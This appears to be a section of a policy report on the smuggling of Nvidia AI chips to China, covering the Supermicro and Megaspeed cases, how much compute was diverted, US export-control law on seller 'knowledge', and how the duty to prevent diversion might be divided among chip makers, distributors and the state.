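The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing power because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100. CNAS assumed that A100s made up a larger share of the 2024 total, and ChinaTalk assumed fewer B200s and B300s in 2025.

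The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, or about 100,000 chips at the prices in the Supermicro case. But two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for recording goods that pass through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips.

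### What courts have confirmed

The total of 282,000 H100-equivalents is based on allegations, some from brokers whom reporters identify only as "Mike" or "William". Epoch AI notes a plea deal for only one entry on its list, a company called Hao Global. That entry covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, well under 1% of the total. One defendant in the Supermicro case, the largest entry, has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The plea makes that entry more credible but does not by itself establish how many servers reached China.

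Export cases take years, and the suspects and records are often abroad, so the lack of convictions is not evidence that the smuggling didn't happen. But it does mean that 282,000 is not a proven minimum. The report treats the figure as neither a minimum nor a maximum, though it describes the true total as almost certainly higher.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people connected with the server builder Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers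 as if for its own use, Supermicro delivered them through its facilities in Taiwan, and the buyer sent them on to China.

The Southeast Asian company paid Supermicro $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often describe that whole sum as diverted, but prosecutors allege only that "most" of the servers the company ordered ended up in China. If they mean most by value, the alleged diversion is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Prosecutors put a dollar figure on the diversion only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

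Those weeks may have been busy because of a change in the law. In messages from the indictment, quoted by Fortune (2026), Liaw urged an executive to "run fast before May 13". The compliance deadline for most of the AI Diffusion Rule was May 15. If that deadline was the reason for the hurry, the people involved expected the rule to hinder them.

The indictment does not name the Southeast Asian company. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed sources, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort, and names Alibaba among the final customers. As of May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused either company (Quartz, 2026). Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026)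 calculates that the unnamed company accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025.

#### How the checks failed

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that he helped produce false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough data center space. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, describes an audit in which Sun supplied photographs and videos of the servers while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

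The servers in the pictures were replicas. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants placed thousands of these non-working copies at sites where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases, including a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025. The real machines had already gone to China. Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas, with serial number labels, for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, so counting the servers and reading their labels would not have revealed the diversion.

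An earlier internal review also found no evidence of diversion. In 2024, after its auditor resigned, Supermicro had a board member examine 11 export transactions. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the alleged scheme was under way at the time.

#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's admission helps the prosecution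 but doesn't bind Liaw or Chang, who remain presumed innocent.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company presents itself as a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy. Gerut notes that the company published few details. It has also received subpoenas from a federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

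Taiwan and Singapore are also investigating sales of Supermicro's servers. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent with Singapore's inquiry. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

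### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, began in 2023 as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

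The difference is 50,000 chips, mostly of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. If all of them went to China, they would add about 111,000 H100-equivalents. But some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites the count left out, and Megaspeed could have resold others lawfully within the region. The diversion model therefore includes the possibility that none reached China.

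The federal inquiry into Megaspeed began before most of the publicity. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates it to 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead on a criminal investigation, but it had announced no charges when the statement came out in November 2026.

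Federal prosecutors in Manhattan are separately examining whether Alice Huang or businesses linked to her helped smuggle Supermicro products. Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer, and Megaspeed appears to be a different company from the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro indictment.

The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the spying claims. The scandal has drawn attention to Megaspeed but provides no evidence about where the missing chips are.

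Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS moved on November 23 to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List. One of the six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever having diverted restricted chips. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. According to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*, it also argues that press reports about it contain claims without verifiable evidence.

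The listing may not change much in practice. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, objected that BIS had left out a designation that would extend the listing to more foreign-made goods, including most Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues in response that the foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips, and that the listing adds a presumption of denial. This seems right for the most powerful chips. But the listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it does not recover the chips the company had already bought.

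### Smuggling on a small scale

Other cases are much smaller. One entry on the Epoch AI list is a student with six A100s (about two H100-equivalents), and another is a merchant in Shenzhen with 60. Reporters in 2024 found many sellers who handled a few dozen chips a month and one who described customers ordering 200 or 300 at a time.

C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of what the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case spent. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight chips.

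Other cases are of intermediate size. Singapore has charged a man named Li over statements he made to Supermicro in November 2023. According to the Singapore Police Force (2026), he falsely claimed that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it was buying and lease them to other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 5,600 H100s. In early October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

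Small vendors may get their chips from large diversion schemes. A vendor with 30 chips, for example, may have bought them from someone who diverted 3,000. The *Financial Times* found that Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese gray market. If small vendors do get their chips this way, stopping a few large schemes would also reduce their supply.

How much small-scale smuggling matters depends on what the controls are for. A few dozen chips are of little use for training a leading AI model, but they may be enough for a university laboratory working on a weapons problem. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. Most of those buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

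### Who could have noticed

In the Supermicro and Luxuriate Your Life cases, the sale looked lawful because the buyer had told the seller it would keep the servers. Megaspeed bought its chips openly, as a data center company would. Any diversion in these cases seems to have happened after delivery.

But a large buyer needs somewhere to put its chips. The unnamed company in the Supermicro case allegedly lacked the space to store or use what it was buying. Its $2.5 billion would have paid for about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 servers. If 95 H100 servers draw about a megawatt, 10,000 would have needed more than 100 megawatts, as much as a very large data center. The landlord and the electricity company would have known that no such site existed, so a false lease works only if the seller doesn't check it with the landlord.

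Supermicro's compliance staff noticed enough to stop shipments. By the prosecutors' account, they failed because a co-founder who sat on the board was among the people who wanted the sales. More information would not have helped much unless someone with the authority to refuse the orders had acted on it.

Outside the company, the shipping firm repackaged the servers and handled them on their way to China, and banks in New York processed the payments, though they may not have known that the goods needed a license. Governments also had clues, since official statistics showed the mismatch in Malaysian trade, and Commerce was already looking into Megaspeed in 2024, well before its imports reached 136,000 chips.

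Most of these clues depend on volume. A buyer who orders one server at a time needs no data center and barely shows up in trade statistics. To catch that buyer, a seller can check little besides the buyer's identity and what happens to the server afterward.

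## Who is responsible: the legal duty and the arguments for dividing it

Several companies in these cases had reason to suspect a buyer. Many rules in the Export Administration Regulations forbid a sale only if the seller knows something about where the goods are going, so whether suspicion makes a seller liable depends largely on how the regulations define "knowledge".

### Knowledge and red flags

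BIS's published definition says that a seller knows a fact if it is certain of the fact or has "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is or will become true. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A distributor that sells 200 servers to a customer after learning that the customer's data center is an empty lot could have knowledge of a diversion, even if nobody has mentioned China.

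The US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same wording since 1988, notably against companies that pay bribes through agents. The wording has been part of the export rules since 1996, according to NYU's blog on compliance and enforcement. In 2004 BIS proposed to drop "high probability" and judge sellers by what a "reasonable person" would know, but the old wording remains. A careless seller is therefore still judged by what it was aware of or chose not to learn, even if a reasonable person might have seen that the order made no sense.

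BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out how sellers should act under this standard. They must look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting an improper destination, user or use. A seller that finds one must inquire about it and reconsider the sale based on the answers. If it still has doubts, it should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for instance in a license application, and wait. A seller that goes ahead despite an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge.

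One of BIS's examples of a red flag is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The warning signs in real cases can be as obvious. Morrison Foerster describes an indictment alleging that smugglers bought AI chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor. ALX Solutions, a California company that allegedly shipped chips through freight forwarders, opened 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for those chips.

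Without a red flag, a seller generally has no duty to "go behind" what the customer says. It may rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in its export filings. BIS limits this rule by forbidding "self-blinding". A company may not, for example, have its sales staff ask customers not to discuss where the goods will go, and BIS usually treats such a policy as making a violation worse. BIS also counts it as a red flag when a supplier cannot tell who will ultimately own or use the goods, particularly goods such as advanced chips, whose sellers would typically know. On that reading, a distributor's order for AI servers is itself a red flag if it doesn't name a customer.

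### Civil and criminal liability

BIS can bring a civil case over an export that lacked a required license even if the exporter made an honest mistake. The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

Civil liability without intent covers fewer sales than it seems to, because if a sale needs a license only when the seller knows of a barred user, a seller that does not know has broken no rule. This was true of H100 servers going to Malaysia or Singapore until November 2026. Exports to those countries now require a license, so shipping a server to Kuala Lumpur without one is a violation whatever the seller believed about the buyer, unless an exemption applies. This change may affect sellers' behavior more than any refinement of the legal definition of "knowledge".

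BIS has also begun to apply more of the definition. It based one of its 2025 settlements on what the exporter had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) calls this an escalation.

Foreign resellers are liable on the same terms as American ones, although BIS has more trouble enforcing the rules against them. A chip maker is seldom liable after a resale, because someone else made the unlawful transfer. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the chip maker is liable only if it had knowledge of the reseller's plan. If it has heard nothing about the final buyer, it has no red flag to investigate, so its legal risk falls as smugglers get better at hiding that buyer.

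### When a data center will not name its customers

BIS departed from this approach in November 2026 for sales to data centers abroad. To show that it did not know of a restricted rental, a supplier must now be able to give BIS information about how the data center checks its customers and their owners. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, the rule, as quoted in National Law Review, presumes that the supplier has "knowledge" unless the supplier resolves the problem before proceeding.

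Suppose a data center in Sweden orders 1,000 B200s and says its contracts forbid it from naming its tenants. Before the rule, the supplier could have argued that confidentiality is normal in this business and that nothing pointed to China. Now BIS can presume the supplier knows that the data center will rent more than the permitted amount to restricted companies. If the supplier ships without a license, it has to overcome that presumption.

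BIS also requires suppliers to pass some of the duty on to recipients. For shipments without a license, the supplier must tell the recipient to follow BIS's customer guidance, according to National Law Review.

The presumption is useful when a data center does not disclose its tenants, but much less useful when it lies, because a convincing false list would satisfy the supplier's question. The presumption also concerns rental, so an operator that plans to move its servers to China could provide an accurate list of its few tenants. In that case, the supplier still depends on ordinary red flags.

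### Fault, profit, knowledge and cost

Current law sets out what a seller may not do. There are four common grounds for deciding whether Congress should require more of the seller or of someone else. The duty could go to whoever is at fault, whoever profits, whoever knows most, or whoever can prevent diversion at the least cost. People often mix these grounds together, although they would place the duty on different parties.

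The people who lie are mainly at fault. They are often resellers or data center operators, and in the Supermicro case they allegedly include insiders at the server builder. A distributor is at fault if it ships despite an unexplained red flag, and a chip maker is at fault if it disregards what it has learned. The state can be at fault too. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024, yet Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. Fault is the right basis for sending someone to prison, but assigning it does not help much with prevention because smuggling is already illegal.

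If responsibility is divided according to profit, the chip maker bears the largest share. Nvidia keeps far more of a server's price as profit than the companies that assemble and distribute servers, which have thin margins. A data center that resells its chips earns a markup. The US government earns nothing from the smuggling, although The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that President Trump's investment accounts hold millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage the investments independently and denies any conflict of interest.

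But Nvidia's total profit is a poor measure of what it gains from diversion. When lawful customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can turn down a suspicious order and sell the chips to them at about the same price. A server builder that asks too many questions may lose the order to a competitor. Server builders and distributors may therefore be more tempted than Nvidia to ignore signs of diversion, even though they earn less per chip. Nvidia's profit is thus a better reason to make it pay for prevention than to make it do all the prevention work itself.

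If the duty goes to whoever knows most, it falls first on the data center. Nvidia knows little about each sale, but it supplies many server builders and might notice a customer that is buying through several of them. The government has export filings, intelligence and contacts with foreign police, and it can share some of what it learns. In March 2024, BIS began sending companies lists of foreign firms that, according to commercial data, were diverting goods to Russia. It may send a list even to a company that has never dealt with the firms named. It could do the same for buyers of AI chips.

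However, what each party knows depends partly on the rules. A company that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to learn less, so it would be odd to excuse it for knowing little.

Economists and lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", a term from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work on accidents. Which party that is depends on the size of the order. Suppose a thorough visit to a buyer's site costs $50,000. That is 0.002% of the $2.5 billion spent by the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case, so the server builder could have afforded dozens of visits. But it is nearly 19% of the value of the average shipment that C4ADS traced, which was $268,000, and no distributor would pay that. Small orders need a check that costs a few dollars a chip, and if that check has to be part of the chip, only the chip maker can put it there.

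An honest data center can prevent diversion more cheaply than anyone else, by not reselling its chips, but imposing that duty on a dishonest one achieves nothing. Private companies cannot perform some other tasks at any price. Nvidia, for example, cannot buy the power to search a warehouse or obtain a bank's records, whereas a government that has this power can use it at fairly low cost.

### Should the chip maker carry most of the duty?

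The case for putting most of the duty on the chip maker can combine these grounds:

1. Almost all the smuggled chips in the main cases come from one company, Nvidia, while resellers are numerous and can reopen under new names.
2. Nvidia can find out much more about where its chips go, and can refuse to supply buyers who won't tell it.
3. It earns more from the trade than anyone else, so it can afford the work.
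4. As long as its liability depends on knowledge, it has a reason to find out less than it could.
5. Congress should therefore give Nvidia a duty to prevent diversion that does not depend on what it happens to know.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, but he mainly argued that Nvidia can see little of how this happens. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* quotes him as saying that the chips leak out "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that he said Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but has very little visibility beyond them.

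Huang (2026) told the committee in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex and needs industry and government to work together.

Senators of both parties were unimpressed. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said, "Success does not immunize you from responsibility" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of denying that there was evidence of smuggling after newspapers had reported it, and of risking national security to increase profits. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, said Huang had "sold out" the country to keep the stock price high. Pete Ricketts, a Republican,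 questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Most of these replies concern Nvidia's motives and do not answer Huang's point, since even a greedy company may be unable to see where its chips go. Scott more usefully asked for a full account of Nvidia's revenue and shipments in Singapore, Thailand and the rest of Southeast Asia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says computers with its chips are being smuggled* reports that Huang agreed to provide it. These figures could show which countries have bought more chips than their data centers can plausibly hold, though not where a particular chip went.

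Huang's own account of Megaspeed is better evidence against the claim that Nvidia can see very little. Nvidia's staff visited the company's sites and asked to look inside boxes of servers not yet installed. They came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from them, according to The Korea Times, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. So Nvidia could inspect a very large customer and cut it off, but it would have much more trouble doing the same with a trader in Shenzhen who has 30 secondhand chips.

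Surely no company can stop smuggling alone, but the argument would give Nvidia most of the duty, not all of it. Nvidia can be obliged to do its part even if success also depends on customs officers and distributors.

In the written statement, Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. The legal test is broader than belief, so a company could truthfully say this and still have been aware of a high probability of diversion, or have avoided learning of it. The statement therefore does not establish whether Nvidia broke the law, though Huang maintains that it complied.

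It is also unclear who inside Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. House members who questioned Huang and Teter that week said that Huang had described Teter as responsible, but that Teter had told them he was not in charge of it. BIS's guidance advises companies to have procedures for bringing red flags to responsible senior officials, and warns that failing to do so could count as self-blinding. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer.

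Penalizing Nvidia for every chip that turned up in China, however it got there, could hurt lawful buyers, which is a better objection than Huang's. Nvidia would have good reason to stop supplying small companies in places like Malaysia and India, because it cannot check them cheaply, and would probably concentrate on a few giant American customers. Some members of Congress might welcome that, but a start-up in Penang would lose its supply because of what others in its region had done. The argument for holding Nvidia responsible is therefore more convincing for a duty to investigate large customers and build in inexpensive safeguards than for liability for every diverted chip.

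### Should the state carry it?

Huang also wrote that the government "sets policy" and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. This could be extended into a different argument, that companies should follow clear instructions and the state should be responsible for preventing diversion. On this view, the controls protect the public as a whole, so the public should pay to enforce them, as it pays for the police. Only governments can compel people to produce records, arrest them or ask another government to search a warehouse. And a seller that checks its customers more strictly than its competitors do loses orders to them, so voluntary effort will always fall short.

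Warren agreed that the government had failed. She said that the administration "had the tools" to stop the chips, and that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. But Warren still held Nvidia responsible, and accused it of lobbying successfully against new restrictions on chip sales in the previous year's defense bill. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that Huang's closeness to the president had compromised national security.

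If Warren is right about the lobbying, the claim that Nvidia simply follows policies set by others is weaker. Lobbying is lawful, and companies must comply even with rules they lobbied against, but a company deserves little credit for following a rule that it helped to keep weak.

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the most workable ways to verify compliance today rely on private companies working alongside it. BIS itself calls industry a "front line of defense". The US government also does not always act as a single body. When BIS announced the November rule, it described the text as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Companies can fairly ask the government to settle its position before it punishes them.

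The point about competition is the most persuasive part of this argument, but it is a reason to put every seller under the same rule, and that rule could well require companies to check their customers. The state must keep the work that depends on its powers, such as compelling people to produce evidence, punishing offenders and dealing with other governments. It should also pass warnings to sellers, who cannot act on a suspicion that only Commerce has.

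### How far the comparison with banks goes

Governments have already made private companies responsible for spotting other people's crimes. Banks in the United States must verify their customers' identities, identify the owners of companies that open accounts, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the Treasury. Congress gave banks these duties, whether or not they had done anything wrong, because money launderers need banks, much as smugglers need someone to sell them chips.

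BIS has extended some of this work to its own rules. According to a summary of its advice, *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (2024), BIS advises banks to screen customers against government lists, ask some of them to certify that they obey the export rules, and check transactions for red flags afterward. A bank that finds a problem should do whatever is needed to prevent violations before it handles more business for the same parties. BIS accepts that exporters usually know more than banks about whether the rules cover an item. But according to the law firm MassPoint, banks may not rely unreasonably on customers' assurances or willfully blind themselves.

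The comparison with banks works best for a seller's first meeting with a customer. A distributor can ask who owns a company, where its money comes from and whether its business makes sense, and it can refuse to deal if the answers are poor. But a distributor may sell a server once and learn nothing more about it, whereas a bank sees its customer's payments for as long as the account is open. Money leaving a bank usually goes to another bank with similar duties, while a server may go to a three-person reseller that no regulator has ever visited. Banks also have a reason to keep good records even when nothing has gone wrong, because examiners inspect them routinely, which doesn't happen to most sellers of servers.

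A bank may also have to report a suspicious transaction that it declines, whereas BIS's guidance lets a seller with unresolved doubts simply refrain from the sale. The buyer is then free to try another seller. A reporting duty like the banks' would let BIS warn other sellers, and it would add little work for the seller making the report, who has already identified the suspicious buyer. The risk is that nervous sellers would report almost everyone, leaving a small agency with thousands of useless reports.

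Chips are in one respect easier to police than money in a bank account, because each chip has a serial number. A company that finds a chip in the wrong place can in principle work out who first bought it.

### Colluding employees, an incurious seller and a server resold three times

Suppose senior employees help a buyer divert servers, against their company's written policy, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro. The employees are at fault and can go to prison. It is harder to say whether their employer "knew". BIS warns in its guidance that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, but Export Law Blog points out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations explains when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. American courts generally hold companies responsible for what employees do in the course of their work and at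 least partly for the company's benefit, even when the employees were told not to do it. A sale that brings in revenue would often meet that test.

Here the other three grounds favor giving the company a heavy duty. It received the money, and its compliance staff had seen enough to be suspicious. It could also have prevented the scheme at little expense by barring anyone who gained from a sale from lifting a hold on it. A civil penalty would encourage boards to make that change even where the directors were deceived. The chip maker is much less responsible, because it sold to an established server builder whose own insiders were allegedly hiding the truth.

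A distributor might have no compliance policy and sell AI servers to anyone who pays, without asking what they are for. It can argue that it did not blind itself, because it never told its staff to avoid the subject, and it sees few red flags because its customers volunteer nothing. Sellers generally do not have to verify what customers tell them, so this could be a decent defense. It is weaker for AI chips, because an unknown final user is itself a red flag.

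The defense is even weaker for sales to data centers abroad. A supplier that never asked a data center for information could argue that the November rule's presumption doesn't apply, because the rule's wording covers only a data center that declines or is unable to provide it. But BIS expects the supplier to have obtained the information, and a supplier with nothing on file would struggle to show that it lacked knowledge. That seems right, because the distributor could easily have asked by email, and excusing it would reward sellers for not asking.

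In the last case, a server builder sells a server to a company in Kuala Lumpur, which resells it to another company in the same city. The second company sells it to a trader in Singapore, who sends it to Shenzhen. In 2024 the resales within Kuala Lumpur and to Singapore would have been lawful if neither seller had knowledge of a barred buyer. Only the trader would clearly have broken the rules. Today each resale needs its own license unless an exemption applies, so the diversion may begin with the resale within Kuala Lumpur, even if both companies there are honest.

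The EAR forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with the goods. This prohibition, which BIS applied to Huawei's chips, covers financing, servicing and repairing them as well as selling them (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025). A bank that lends against the server, or a technician who repairs it, could therefore be liable if they know about that early violation.

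Nvidia and the server builder are not liable unless they knew the server would be diverted. They may hear of the server again if its owner in Shenzhen asks for a repair or an upgrade. BIS treats a service request as a red flag when there is reason to doubt that the equipment had the license it needed, so the company must look into the server's history before helping. If the owner never asks, none of the earlier sellers has an ordinary business reason to learn where the server is. Finding it then requires either a signal from the hardware or an investigator who can trace the sales from one company to the next.

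## What chip makers, server builders and distributors can check

A seller has the most control over a server before shipping, when the seller can ask questions, wait for answers and refuse the order. After delivery, the seller depends on the buyer's cooperation, and after a resale, the seller may not know whom to ask.

### Who the buyer is

A know-your-customer check begins with documents. According to Avellar and Grunewald, chip sellers usually collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some compare these with the local business registry. These checks may expose a careless front company, but the customer supplies most of the information. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes the same point about end-use certificates, in which buyers state what they will do with the goods. Sellers need other evidence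 because smugglers won't admit their plans on a form.

For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers also identify the buyer's directors, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and the address where the chips will run. The seller would then check the names against the government's lists of restricted parties. If a Singapore company belongs to a Hong Kong company, which belongs to a Beijing firm on one of those lists, a seller who looks up only the Singapore company will find no match. Commercial services such as WireScreen search corporate filings for such links.

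These services depend on their records, and a new company has few. Tom's Hardware reports that Sugon, a Chinese company under US restrictions, formed another company, Nettrix, to acquire Nvidia chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the stricter check as moderately effective, meaning a sophisticated buyer can evade it. Their ratings are judgments rather than test results.

A seller can also identify the buyer correctly but be deceived about its plans. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that Singapore's police announced fraud charges against three companies in the Aperia group in July 2026. The charges allege that Aperia officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. One company in the group was an official Nvidia cloud partner, which would have reassured most sellers.

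The seller pays for the staff and databases, and honest customers face delays. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports a complaint from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia, that customers there who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance under BIS's November rule. Rudometkin said he was willing to accept this if it gets the products to the right people.

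### Whether the order makes sense

Sellers can also check whether an order fits the buyer's finances, business and buildings. Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company under investigation, imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from, according to Thairath Online. Data center companies often buy chips with loans or customers' advance payments, so this doesn't prove diversion. But a seller could have asked who was paying, and the answer might have revealed who expected to use the chips.

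Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing an order's size with the buyer's stated business when a seller relies on that check alone, because a buyer with moderate resources can set up a front company whose stated business justifies a large order. A neocloud is especially good cover because it could plausibly order almost any number of chips. Checking the building is more reliable than checking the business plan if the seller contacts the landlord or power company directly. The seller pays for this check, but the cost is small compared with the value of a large order. Local auditors may be better at checking customers, because some countries' business records are hard to obtain and customers can falsify the copies they provide.

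These comparisons fail for small purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutes often bought restricted chips inside large contracts covering many products, from resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia's goods. One state-owned institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Nvidia's official sellers had no part in such a sale, so they could only have stopped the chips earlier.

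### Contracts and sales records

CNAS recommended in 2025 that BIS work with chip companies on stricter contracts and audits. The proposals included forbidding customers to resell chips, verifying customers' addresses and regularly auditing distributors' sales data (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

A ban on resale can give the seller grounds to end supply or claim damages. It does not detect resale by itself, but the same contract can give the seller a right to visit the buyer. The ban binds only the company that signed, and it is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to risk prison. It costs the seller almost nothing. Honest buyers bear most of the cost, because they can no longer freely sell old chips to help pay for new ones. Requiring the seller's consent to a resale would burden them less than a complete ban.

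Nvidia can use its commercial terms to demand more than this. In early November 2026, it reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its tracking program to get official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). It has also told neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. That limit is consistent with BIS's claim that a license was already required when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power, but it doesn't satisfy the November rule. Under Nvidia's limit, a data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese clients, more than six times the 757 that the rule allows without a license.

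An auditor can trace a sample of chips by serial number through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak because people forge documents, and they think tracing every chip would be impossible. They consider it most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers. The company or its auditor pays for the check. Only a few large distributors supply the many resellers, so auditing those few would cover a good part of the trade.

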